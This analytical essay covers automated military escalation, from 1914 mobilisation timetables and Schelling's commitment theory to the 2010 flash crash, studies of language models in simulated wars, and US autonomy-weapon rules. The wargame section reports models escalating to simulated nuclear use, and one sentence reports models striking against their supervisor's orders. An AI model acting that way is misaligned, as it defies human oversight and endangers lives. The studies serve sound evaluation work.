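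The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that the First World War was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables" (quoted by Derrick in *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*). Many historians answer that the statesmen chose it. In *New Light on 1914?*, Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017) debate how far Taylor's claim holds. Marc Trachtenberg points out that Russian ministers decided on 24 and 25 July to stand by Serbia even if it meant war. Their efforts to keep the preparations secret suggest that they knew the risk. Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker put more weight on Germany, whose leaders they believe wanted a war before Russia grew too strong. Copeland considers the exact order of the mobilisations a distraction.

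Van Evera takes the plans seriously but calls the role of Russia's inflexible plans "overblown". Germany apparently decided to attack when it learned of Russia's partial mobilisation, before it knew of the general one. But the same news led the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, to demand at 3 a.m. on 30 July that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated settlement. Trachtenberg, who describes the chancellor as pulled in both directions, accepts that Russia's general mobilisation cut the diplomacy short, but adds that the diplomacy had become serious only because Russia was mobilising.

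The timetables also reflected earlier choices. Van Evera argues that planners left out limited options because they believed that whoever attacked first would win, and that officers in both countries exaggerated how hard it would be to change the plans. This weakens Taylor's claim but does not refute it. Ministers in July 1914 could have refused to mobilise, but they could not get a workable smaller mobilisation from a staff that had never prepared one.

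### A minimal model of two-sided alert

Simple algebra shows how two plans that each look moderate can be dangerous together. Suppose that side X sets its alert level at a fixed amount, a, plus k times Y's level, and that Y sets its own at b plus m times X's:

X = a + kY

Y = b + mX

Here a and b are the levels each side would keep if the other stood down completely, while k and m measure how strongly each reacts. Putting the second equation into the first gives X = a + kb + kmX, and therefore

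X = (a + kb) / (1 − km)

The two sides settle at this level only if k × m is below 1. If X raises its alert by one unit, Y responds with m units, and X then responds with km units. Each further round multiplies the increase by km again, so the increases shrink towards zero if km is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

When a and b are both 1, raising k and m from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the resting level from 5 to 10. When k and m are 1.1, there is no resting level. The table shows the levels of two sides that both start at 1 and then react in each round to the other's level in the previous round.

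| k and m | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 20 | Resting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 3.3 | 6.1 | 15.9 | 57.3 | None |

In the third round the three cases still look much alike, so a commander watching the other side's alert rise would have trouble telling whether it would level off. Planners can't work this out beforehand either, because each side fixes its own value without knowing the other's. With a k of 0.9, the pair is stable if m is 1 and unstable if m is 1.2. X alone can make the pair stable by choosing a low enough k. If its planners think m could be almost 2, a k of 0.5 is safe, but X would then respond weakly if Y really were preparing to attack.

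The speed of the responses determines how many rounds take place before anyone can change k or m. If each response took a day or two, as in 1914, 20 rounds would take about a month. Software that responded once a second would complete them in 20 seconds.

The model simplifies alert to one number that each side sees correctly, and it assumes that forces stand down as easily as they step up. Real plans move in jumps, as Russia's did, and forces can go no higher than full alert. Leaders can also change their responses partway through, and a rise in one side's alert may persuade the other to back down, as Bethmann Hollweg's night telegram suggests. The model describes how two forces might reach full alert, but it does not explain why one of them would then fire.

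### Schelling's case for giving up the choice

The argument for automatic responses rests on the possibility that the other side will back down. The economist Thomas Schelling set out this argument in the 1960s in his book *Arms and Influence*. Its chapter *The Art of Commitment* starts from the difficulty of making some threats believable. A government may promise to fight for a distant ally, but an enemy can see that the government might prefer not to when the time comes.

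One solution is to give up the choice, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. The army cannot retreat, so an enemy who keeps advancing has to expect a fight. The enemy now has what Schelling, borrowing a legal term, calls the "last clear chance" to avoid that fight. In the model, a high k may keep the alert low if Y learns of it before Y first moves. A president who keeps every option open may invite an attack by an enemy who expects the mildest response.

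Leaders have sometimes claimed that they would have no choice in how they responded. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks to hold Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically." In October 1962 President Kennedy announced that any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Americas would require "a full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union. This contradicted his policy of matching the response to the attack. Schelling thought the threat was believable enough to be useful, but also that merely announcing it must have made a single explosion somewhat more likely to start an all-out nuclear war.

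Error is therefore the first risk. Schelling's argument holds only if the opponent understands the commitment and controls its own forces. An automatic response cannot deter a launch that the other government never ordered, or prevent a satellite from registering a reflection as a launch, but either event may trigger it.

Secrecy is a second difficulty. A commitment deters only people who know about it, so a secret system such as Perimeter could not deter an enemy. Yet armed forces have good reasons to hide the details, since an enemy who knows exactly what triggers a response can stay just below that point. Germany concealed its plan to seize Liège in 1914, so other governments had less reason to expect that German mobilisation would lead to an invasion almost at once.

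Third, preset responses can make it harder for either side to back down. Isegoria's blog post *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026) reprints extracts from a later chapter in which Schelling compares bombers with the trains of 1914. Bombers that take off on a warning are safe from attack on the ground. But if their commanders recall them, they return short of fuel and with tired crews, less ready than if they had never left. Standing down then becomes dangerous, and leaders may feel pushed to attack while they still can. If both sides have made it impossible for themselves to retreat, neither has the last clear chance to stop.

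Schelling also saw some value in instability, because governments that fear a crisis could get out of hand may avoid starting one. He compared this to a canoe, which can be safer than a rowboat if its passengers sit more carefully. The argument is reasonable for deliberate provocations, but it applies much less to a faulty circuit, because fear of escalation does not make a fault less likely.

### The flash war argument and the crash of 2010

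In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the defence analyst Paul Scharre argues that rivals will not share their algorithms, so neither can test how its weapons will behave when they meet the other's. Some of these interactions will surprise both sides. If they happen faster than people can follow, a supervisor with the power to intervene may not be able to do so in time, like an inattentive driver in a self-driving car on a motorway. The damage depends on how much harm the weapons can do before somebody regains control. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), he calls the result a "flash war".

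The name comes from the "flash crash" on the US stock market on 6 May 2010. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official report by the staffs of the two US market regulators. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began using an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In 13 minutes it sold about 35,000 contracts, and the price fell by 5.1 per cent.

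The program in effect treated heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. But much of the trading was between fast automated traders. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that they passed more than 27,000 contracts back and forth in about 14 seconds, for a net change of only about 200. Under the 9 per cent rule, the program had to sell some 2,400 more contracts in response to that volume.

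This is a two-sided response like the one in the model. If each contract the program sold led to n contracts of trading in the next minute, the program would then sell another 0.09 × n contracts. Once n passed about 11, each sale would lead to more than one further sale, and the selling would keep growing. Even a response as small as 9 per cent can therefore be unsafe if everyone else reacts strongly enough.

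At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's software stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and over the next 23 minutes they rose by 6.4 per cent. But the pause covered only that contract. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels.

Researchers still dispute what caused the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues find that the fast traders made it worse but did not start it, partly by taking the last available buy orders before slower traders could reach them. Scharre notes that in 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with using such algorithms to manipulate the market, and that a senior official at one of the regulators held the trader significantly responsible for the imbalance of orders. If that is right, the crash happened partly because one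 participant exploited the predictable behaviour of others' software, and an enemy would have every reason to try the same against military systems.

### Where the analogy breaks down

The most important difference between the market and a war is that the exchange could stop every trader in the contract at once, so nobody lost by stopping. Within about two weeks of the crash the SEC, one of the two regulators, was working with exchanges on similar pauses for individual shares, known as circuit breakers. These give people time to react but do not prevent sudden falls. On one day in August 2015, falling and rising prices triggered more than 1,000 of them. Scharre points out that nobody can call "time out" in a war. Each side would have to pause its own weapons without knowing whether the other would do the same.

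In the model, one side could stop the escalation alone by setting its k to zero. However, the model does not include attacks, and a real force that stops responding may be attacked. A five-second pause is riskier for a ship, which could be sunk while its defences are off, than for a trader, who might miss a good price.

Other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. A new price reaches every trader almost immediately, while ships and aircraft take time to move, and a launcher eventually runs out of missiles. Very fast escalation is therefore easier to imagine between drones operating close together, or between systems that jam each other's radios, than between fleets hundreds of miles apart. But trading programs interact every day, so their owners can learn from small failures. Rival weapons may interact for the first time during a crisis, and the damage they do would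 not be reversed within 23 minutes, as the fall in prices was.

Apart from simulated crises, the evidence for a flash war consists mostly of analogies. In a small real example from Iraq in 2003, a US F-16 pilot fired on a US Patriot battery. Scharre reports that the battery's radar had locked on to the F-16, and that the attack destroyed the radar but killed nobody. Each side had reacted to what looked like a threat from the other. Unlike two enemies, they shared a command that could sort out the mistake.

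The crash also does not justify a simple preference for people over software. Automated trading helped to spread the fall, but an automatic pause, designed in advance, helped to end it. In July 1914 people made every important decision, and several days were not enough for them to prevent war.

### Remedies and why states may refuse them

An armed force could build a pause for human review into its systems. For example, its weapons might stop after a set number of engagements until an officer had reviewed what was happening. Scharre credits human operators with preventing the Patriot errors of 2003 from becoming a much longer series of shootdowns, because they could halt the system once they saw that something was wrong. A state may reject such a pause because the enemy could attack during it or use decoys to trigger it.

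The risk of pausing depends on whether the force can survive being hit first. In his chapter, Schelling recommends putting missiles in submarines and hardened silos for this reason. If neither side gains much by striking first, both can follow the rule "When in doubt, wait", and each has less reason to fear that the other will panic. Such forces are expensive, and the solution is hard to apply to an air defence battery, which has to stop an incoming missile before it lands.

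A commander might also limit the area and duration of automated attacks, for example by allowing a group of drones to attack only inside a marked zone and only for 20 minutes. In the unstable case in the table, stopping after five rounds would leave each side at about 6 instead of 57. A state can adopt such limits without an agreement, and they help even if neither side knows the other's settings. But an enemy who discovers them can wait just outside the zone or attack when the time expires. Commanders may also want weapons that keep working after they lose radio contact. A fixed expiry time would be most useful as a safeguard in that situation, but it would also be the greatest disadvantage in battle.

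Hotlines let leaders explain an accident before the other side responds. Washington and Moscow set one up after the Cuban crisis. Scharre doubts that it would have helped much during the Soviet false alarm of 1983, since the United States would have denied a launch whether or not it had made one. In alarm threshold terms, such a denial has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind. Governments have lied at such moments. On 29 July 1914 Sazonov assured the German ambassador that Russia was taking no steps against Germany, which Trachtenberg calls "certainly untrue". A hotline is more useful when the caller can offer information the other side can check, such as the position of a stray drone. A state may still withhold that information if it would reveal a weakness.

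Incident agreements reduce the number of alarming events. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for warships operating near each other, including a ban on simulating attacks by aiming weapons at passing ships. A modern version could set minimum distances for uncrewed vessels or forbid them to lock fire-control radars on to another country's aircraft. States may refuse because they use close approaches to gather intelligence and assert claims to disputed waters. After a violation, it may also be hard to tell whether an officer ordered it or the software malfunctioned.

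Disclosure most directly addresses the problem that each side sets its response without knowing the other's. It would also serve Schelling's purpose, because a threat can deter only if the other side knows about it. But Scharre warns that an enemy who can predict a system's behaviour can manipulate it, for instance by provoking it into firing at the wrong target. A state could reduce this danger by disclosing an upper limit instead of exact rules. If X promised never to raise its alert by more than half of any increase in Y's, Y would know that the pair was stable as long as its own m stayed below 2, without learning which radar tracks X's weapons fire at. Y would still have to trust the promise, because X could change its software overnight, and letting Y inspect the code would reveal the details X wanted to protect.

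## What war games and language model simulations show

Researchers use war games to study how two automated forces would react to each other in a crisis. RAND describes one in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), an exploratory report on conventional conflicts in which forces use AI and autonomous systems. The players could set how much autonomy their systems had, and they changed this setting during the conflict to signal resolve and commitment. The speed of the systems also led to unintended escalation.

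The players used autonomy to show commitment, much as Schelling's army burns a bridge behind it to show that it cannot retreat. However, a force that hands more decisions to its machines also leaves itself less time to correct a mistake. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. A commander who returned some systems to human control to ease tensions might therefore get no response from software on the other side. These findings come from a single game, and RAND recommends running more.

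### What counts as a setting in a language model

Choices people make beforehand shape a language model's advice in a crisis. Developers choose the training text. Most then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and developers adjust the model to give more answers like those rated highly. The organisation that uses the model writes standing instructions, which may include a role, a goal or a deadline. Its staff decide whether the model may answer freely or must pick from a list, and set the temperature, a number that controls how random the answers are. Testers choose how to score the answers, which affects whether the model looks safe enough to use.

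### Eight simulated nations

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early experiment. Eight invented nations, all played by the same model, dealt with one another for 14 simulated days. Each day a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Another model summarised the consequences. Some games began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict.

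The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base. All five showed some escalation, often sudden and hard to predict, and most escalated even in the neutral scenario. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) report in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained with human feedback, escalated most. This suggests that such training reduces escalation, though one model is weak evidence.

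The escalation score gave −2 points for an action such as opening peace negotiations and 60 for a nuclear attack. If a tester adds up the points, 30 rounds of peace talks cancel out one nuclear strike. An average score can hide a nuclear strike, the event a planner most wants to know about, so testers should also count these strikes separately.

These models date from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. Fujimoto and Benz report that a 2025 study of 12 later models, including GPT-4o and o1, found similar results. Some of those models launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not remove the problem. Experiments in 2026 found large differences between models, and between games played by the same model.

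### Changing the instructions before the game

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested whether a setting chosen beforehand could reduce escalation. They reran the neutral version of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, which they expected to be hard to restrain. They changed either the temperature or the instructions and ran ten games with each version.

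One of the three changes added a summary of research on how conflicts escalate. With the other two, the model was instructed to include something more in the private note it writes before acting. In one case this was a strategy that balanced the nation's objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions, and in the other it was ways to de-escalate. Each change added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words.

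| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0, standard instructions | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Research summary added | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Note on balancing objectives and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Note on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Making the model write a note about de-escalation before each decision also cut violent actions by more than 80 per cent. Escalation still grew during the game, but the escalation score on the last day was 6.5 instead of 11.1. Just telling the model about escalation had little effect.

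A low temperature makes a language model more predictable, but it reduces escalation only if the model's most likely choices are already mild. In effect, the program raises the probability of each possible next word to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A simplified example treats a whole decision as one word. If a model has a 90 per cent chance of negotiating and a 10 per cent chance of attacking at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts the chance of an attack to about 1 per cent. But if the chance of an attack starts at 70 per cent, the same change raises it to about 84 per cent.

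The baseline games contained about six nuclear actions in total, and the games with the de-escalation note contained none. That is encouraging, but ten games without a nuclear action are statistically compatible with nuclear use in up to about one game in four. The experiment did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a nation that gave in to every demand would have scored well. Elbaum and Panter accept that escalation is sometimes desirable and want users to fit the model to their needs. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But if fewer than 50 words can halve escalation, a careless sentence might increase it, so their result also supports some caution.

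### Nuclear crises between newer models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the most detailed experiment of that year, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

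The table converts Payne's percentages into counts. Each model played 14 sides, because it took both sides in the game against itself.

| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher | Tactical threshold crossed | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

The 95 per cent figure often quoted in news reports has two meanings in the study. Both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and demonstrations, in 95 per cent of games, and at least one side crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the first meaning in its headline and quotes Payne on the second. The second figure may overstate actual use because Payne's scale places a threat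 of strategic attack above the use of tactical weapons. A side that went straight to the threat would count as having crossed the tactical threshold without firing anything.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the scenario had a deadline. Without one, it lost all four games against other models, and the median of its highest escalation levels was 175 on a scale that ends at 1,000. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and the median rose to 900. In one game, after GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns, Gemini predicted that it would launch a conventional attack on the next turn, but it chose a wide campaign of nuclear strikes. An opponent who relied on GPT-5.2's earlier behaviour to predict its response would have been badly wrong once time was running out. Payne notes that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

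A rule meant to imitate accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. The program occasionally replaced a side's choice with a more violent one and told only that side about the change. GPT-5.2 had chosen a campaign of strikes in one game and a final nuclear warning in another, and the program changed both to all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. The rule is a reasonable way to represent error, but the number of all-out wars depends partly on how often the designer lets accidents happen.

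The models never used any of the eight options to concede or surrender. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. Nuclear threats therefore seldom worked as Schelling's argument would require. This does not show that a government would also refuse to concede.

### Why the models escalated

Researchers disagree about whether the escalation comes from the models or from the games. Payne suggests that training from human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, which a deadline could overcome. Even in its most extreme choices, the model tried to limit strikes to military targets. Payne could not inspect the training, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

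Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to the text models learn from. Writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials express their doubts in private.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that escalation comes from the design of the games. The two analysts, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had models play out a border crisis between two nuclear powers, with no set goals and no list of moves. The two sides avoided war, and did so again when one side had new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. They ran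 each version only a few times, so chance may explain some of the difference.

If the models were the same throughout, their training alone cannot explain why they behaved differently in the third version, though it may explain why a demanding goal led to nuclear weapons rather than hard bargaining. Payne's games had conditions for victory, and some scenarios included a warning to the leader that "this opportunity may not come again", which Claude cited as a reason to press its advantage. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) also found that wording mattered. Models took more risks when a scenario described their position as a loss, but they chose the riskiest option only once in more than 700 decisions. League and Dawson propose running a few hundred games with one fixed model, varying the goals and the list of moves separately. Such a test would be inexpensive, and a planner could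 use it to judge whether the choice of model or the wording of its orders is the greater concern.

### Asking the same question five times

A staff officer is more likely to ask a model for advice than to let it run a country. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on this simpler task, using 151 scenarios written by specialists, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country the model advised and some of the wording, and asked each version of a question five times, with the options in random order.

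In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Almost all of these were threats, and each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. These results differ from Payne's partly because these models answered one question and did not have to respond to an opponent over many turns.

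The answers were also unstable. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked a question once would not know whether the answer would change if it were asked again. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, as Gemini gave the most consistent answers and also recommended nuclear use most often, though still rarely.

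The country a model advised affected its recommendations more than the wording of the scenario did. Models recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike changed the rate by at most about 8 percentage points. Some of the difference between countries may reflect their real policies, as the models often mentioned China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But Elbaum and Panter report that in an earlier benchmark, which used different models and questions, models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. A result for one country or type of question may therefore not apply to another.

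The list of options also affected the results. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation answers and in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. All 14 proposed cooperation with conditions, which models could report only as cooperation or refusal under the original list.

### Comparisons with human players

The benchmark has no human answers. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is older but offers the fullest comparison with experts. In the study, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised a US president in a crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated similar teams. The players first set rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon, then responded after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

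GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. For GPT-4 the number was 10, and for GPT-4o it was 9. All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for automated targeting.

Lamparth and colleagues also tested standing instructions. The president's priorities were to protect American personnel, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. Including them in the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels, perhaps because avoiding escalation came last. Other instructions had no measurable effect. Teams that the researchers described to the models as "strict pacifists" chose much the same actions as teams of "aggressive sociopaths". An organisation cannot assume that a model will follow an instruction or interpret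 it as its author meant.

Lamparth and colleagues told some teams of experts that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, and found no significant effect on the experts' choices. People who set rules in advance may therefore give too little weight to how often a system makes mistakes.

Other comparisons do not support a general claim that models are more aggressive than people. In a Taiwan Strait game reported in NSI's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), the human team repeatedly escalated while the AI played defensively. In an example from *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), a human participant sent ships through the Taiwan Strait to assert freedom of navigation. Some models did the same, and others chose exercises with allies. Human players are an imperfect standard, since they too know that nobody will die.

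### What a planner can learn from the simulations

Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide data about models, not about how human leaders would behave in a nuclear crisis. League and Dawson accept this but think models are worth studying because they will probably advise those leaders. For a planner who intends to use a model, the simulations are most useful for comparing settings. If adding a deadline to the instructions makes the model recommend much more violent options, the planner has found a problem before a crisis, even though the game was invented.

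The simulations cannot establish how likely a model's advice is to start or widen a real war. Nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other, so the most important results cannot be checked against history. Lower levels of conflict offer more historical evidence. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares its models' actions with those of governments in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. But a model's training data may include accounts of the same disputes, so the model may be repeating what happened. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game.

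More runs make an estimate more precise, but they do not correct a bias in the scenario or the model. Measuring rare events still requires many runs. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model uses nuclear weapons in fewer than one game in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 games in which it never used them, and the result would apply only to games of that kind.

The planner should also test the whole system that staff will use, including its instructions, documents and software tools, because Jensen and colleagues warn that it may behave differently from the basic model. League and Dawson recommend keeping the model version fixed during a study, since suppliers update their products. It makes sense to keep it fixed after the tests too, because an update could change the model's advice even if the staff's instructions stayed the same.

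## United States rules on human judgement over the use of force

A planner who finds a dangerous setting before a crisis needs rules that oblige someone to deal with it. In the United States, the main rules for weapons are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The directive is the Pentagon's own policy, and the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress. In June 2026 a Senate committee proposed turning much of it into law, while the administration was pressing the armed forces to adopt AI and drones faster.

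### What the directive requires

The directive's central rule requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. The Center for Strategic and International Studies article *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, points out that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons and that the phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in Pentagon policy. The directive also does not define "appropriate", and the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* criticises both the 2012 original and the revision for this.

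Because the rule covers commanders as well as operators, the judgement can be made well before the weapon fires. Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack air defence radars in a marked area for 20 minutes. The commander has judged the kind of target, the place and the time, but nobody has judged the particular radar that the drone hits. Whether that is enough depends on how likely the situation is to change before the attack. The directive limits this risk by requiring a weapon to finish within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator.

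The operator's display must also make clear which actions the system will take by itself and which it leaves to the operator. Such a display might have helped the Patriot tactical director who in 2003 ordered launchers to "ready" without realising that batteries in automatic mode would then fire.

The directive allows for some mistakes. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging. This describes a trade-off between false alarms and misses. But the directive specifies neither an acceptable error rate nor the relative harm of the two errors, so the officials who approve a weapon must decide both, even if they don't write them down.

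### Senior review and its exemptions

The directive distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by how precisely the operator has chosen the target. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank does not count as such a group. An operator who sends a missile at three tanks on a road is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon, while one who tells it to attack any tank of a given model in the valley is using an autonomous one.

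Homing missiles that find their target after launch can still count as semi-autonomous if the operators' procedures make it as likely as possible that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches on. The category depends partly on how people use the missile. The interceptor that hit the F/A-18 in 2003 shows how such procedures can fail, since its seeker found an aircraft that no one had chosen.

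Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the forces receive them. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The Pentagon's research chief joins them for the first review and its acquisition chief for the second. According to the Department of Defense, these systems do not need the review:

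- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles with people in them against sudden or mass attacks, if they engage equipment rather than people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

Mines, cyber weapons and unarmed drones are outside the directive altogether.

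The automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis appear to fit the second exemption. The exemption makes sense because such systems have little time to act and mostly fire at missiles. But it depends on how the Pentagon intends to use the weapon, and both Patriot shootdowns of 2003 happened while crews were using it as intended, against what they took for missiles. Exempt systems must still meet the general standard and pass tests and a legal review, but they do not receive the extra scrutiny from officials outside the programme, who might have asked how often friendly aircraft would cross the battery's sector.

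Breaking Defense, a news site, reported that the 2023 revision turned a vague review into a workable procedure, with a flow chart and a working group to advise on it, but added no major limits. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told the site that the revision might sound like more regulation, but he thought it was meant to give project managers a "green light".

The review that the White House ordered had not changed the 2023 definitions by July 2026. That month, Just Security argued for updating the definitions rather than starting again.

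### Would a new threshold or target list trigger a review?

Under the directive, grounds for a new senior review include substantial changes to a weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or environment, or to the countermeasures expected from an enemy. The table applies this wording to common changes, but its answers are interpretations, not official rulings.

| Change to an approved autonomous weapon | New senior review? | Reason |
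|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain its target-recognition model, and it behaves very differently | Probably | Algorithms are a listed ground |
| Staff lower its alarm threshold but keep the same software | Unclear | The directive does not mention such values |
| Planners add another radar to a list of radars | No | The kind of target is the same |
| Planners add trucks to a list of radars | Yes, unless the approval covered trucks | Intended targets are a listed ground |
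| The force moves it from open desert to a city | Probably | The operating environment is a listed ground |
| A commander raises the casualty limit | Probably not | The limit is an order and not part of the weapon |
| A crew switches from semi-automatic to automatic mode | No, if the approval covered both | Officials review a weapon with both modes as autonomous |

A lawyer could argue that the threshold is part of the algorithm, or that it is just a control the crew may adjust. This uncertainty matters because changing the threshold can be as dangerous as changing the software. In the earlier Iraq example, a tenfold rise in the error rate raised the expected false alarms from about four to 41. Staff could cause the same rise by lowering the threshold, even if the mission, place and kind of target stayed the same.

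Approving officials could settle this by writing a permitted range into each approval, with test results from both ends of the range, though the directive does not require them to. Any value outside the range would then clearly be unapproved.

It also requires testers to look for new "operating states", meaning new conditions the system can be in, after a software change. They may have to retest the whole system if it can now move between states in new ways. Such testing could have exposed the danger of combining standby with automatic mode in 2003, but commanders had created that combination from existing settings, without changing any software. Another clause requires commanders to use a weapon consistently with its design, testing and training, which might have covered their improvisation if someone had noticed the conflict.

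Before a weapon that needs senior review enters service, the reviewing officials must also check that someone will monitor changes in its environment, data and use. This provision comes closer than any other in the directive to addressing a shift in the base rate. It would work best if the monitors had a figure to compare with what they observed, such as the number of friendly flights per missile that the designers had assumed.

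The directive's senior review mostly doesn't cover target lists. If a person selects each building on a list, the weapon that hits it is semi-autonomous, regardless of the entry's age or the software that suggested it. The software itself might not count as a weapon system. An outdated record like the one reported at Minab would therefore not trigger a review, and neither would lowering the score required to mark someone as a target. The law of war and normal targeting procedures still apply, but they don't require three senior officials to examine how the list was made.

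### The Senate committee's 2027 defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved new rules in June 2026 in its draft of the annual defence bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes them as largely supportive of autonomous weapons because they urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force.

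It explains these phrases in more detail than the directive does. A person must be able to supervise the system and to intervene or end an engagement. The system must have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, send its controllers enough data to monitor it, and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

The requirement to keep those records could be the most useful one for anyone examining settings. Investigators could reconstruct the Vincennes case only because Aegis had taped what its sensors and operators did. With a learned model, no one can write out the full logic of a decision, so a useful record would have to include the model's version, its inputs, the score it gave and the threshold in force. Investigators could then see whether a commander had lowered the threshold the day before.

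The draft would also set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Patriot's history suggests why this is worthwhile, since tests had shown years before 2003 that the system tended to misclassify objects, but the crews never learned of it. Calculating an error rate would also require units to report how many objects their systems had tracked, because ten near misses in 1,000 tracks would be alarming but ten in a million might be a good result.

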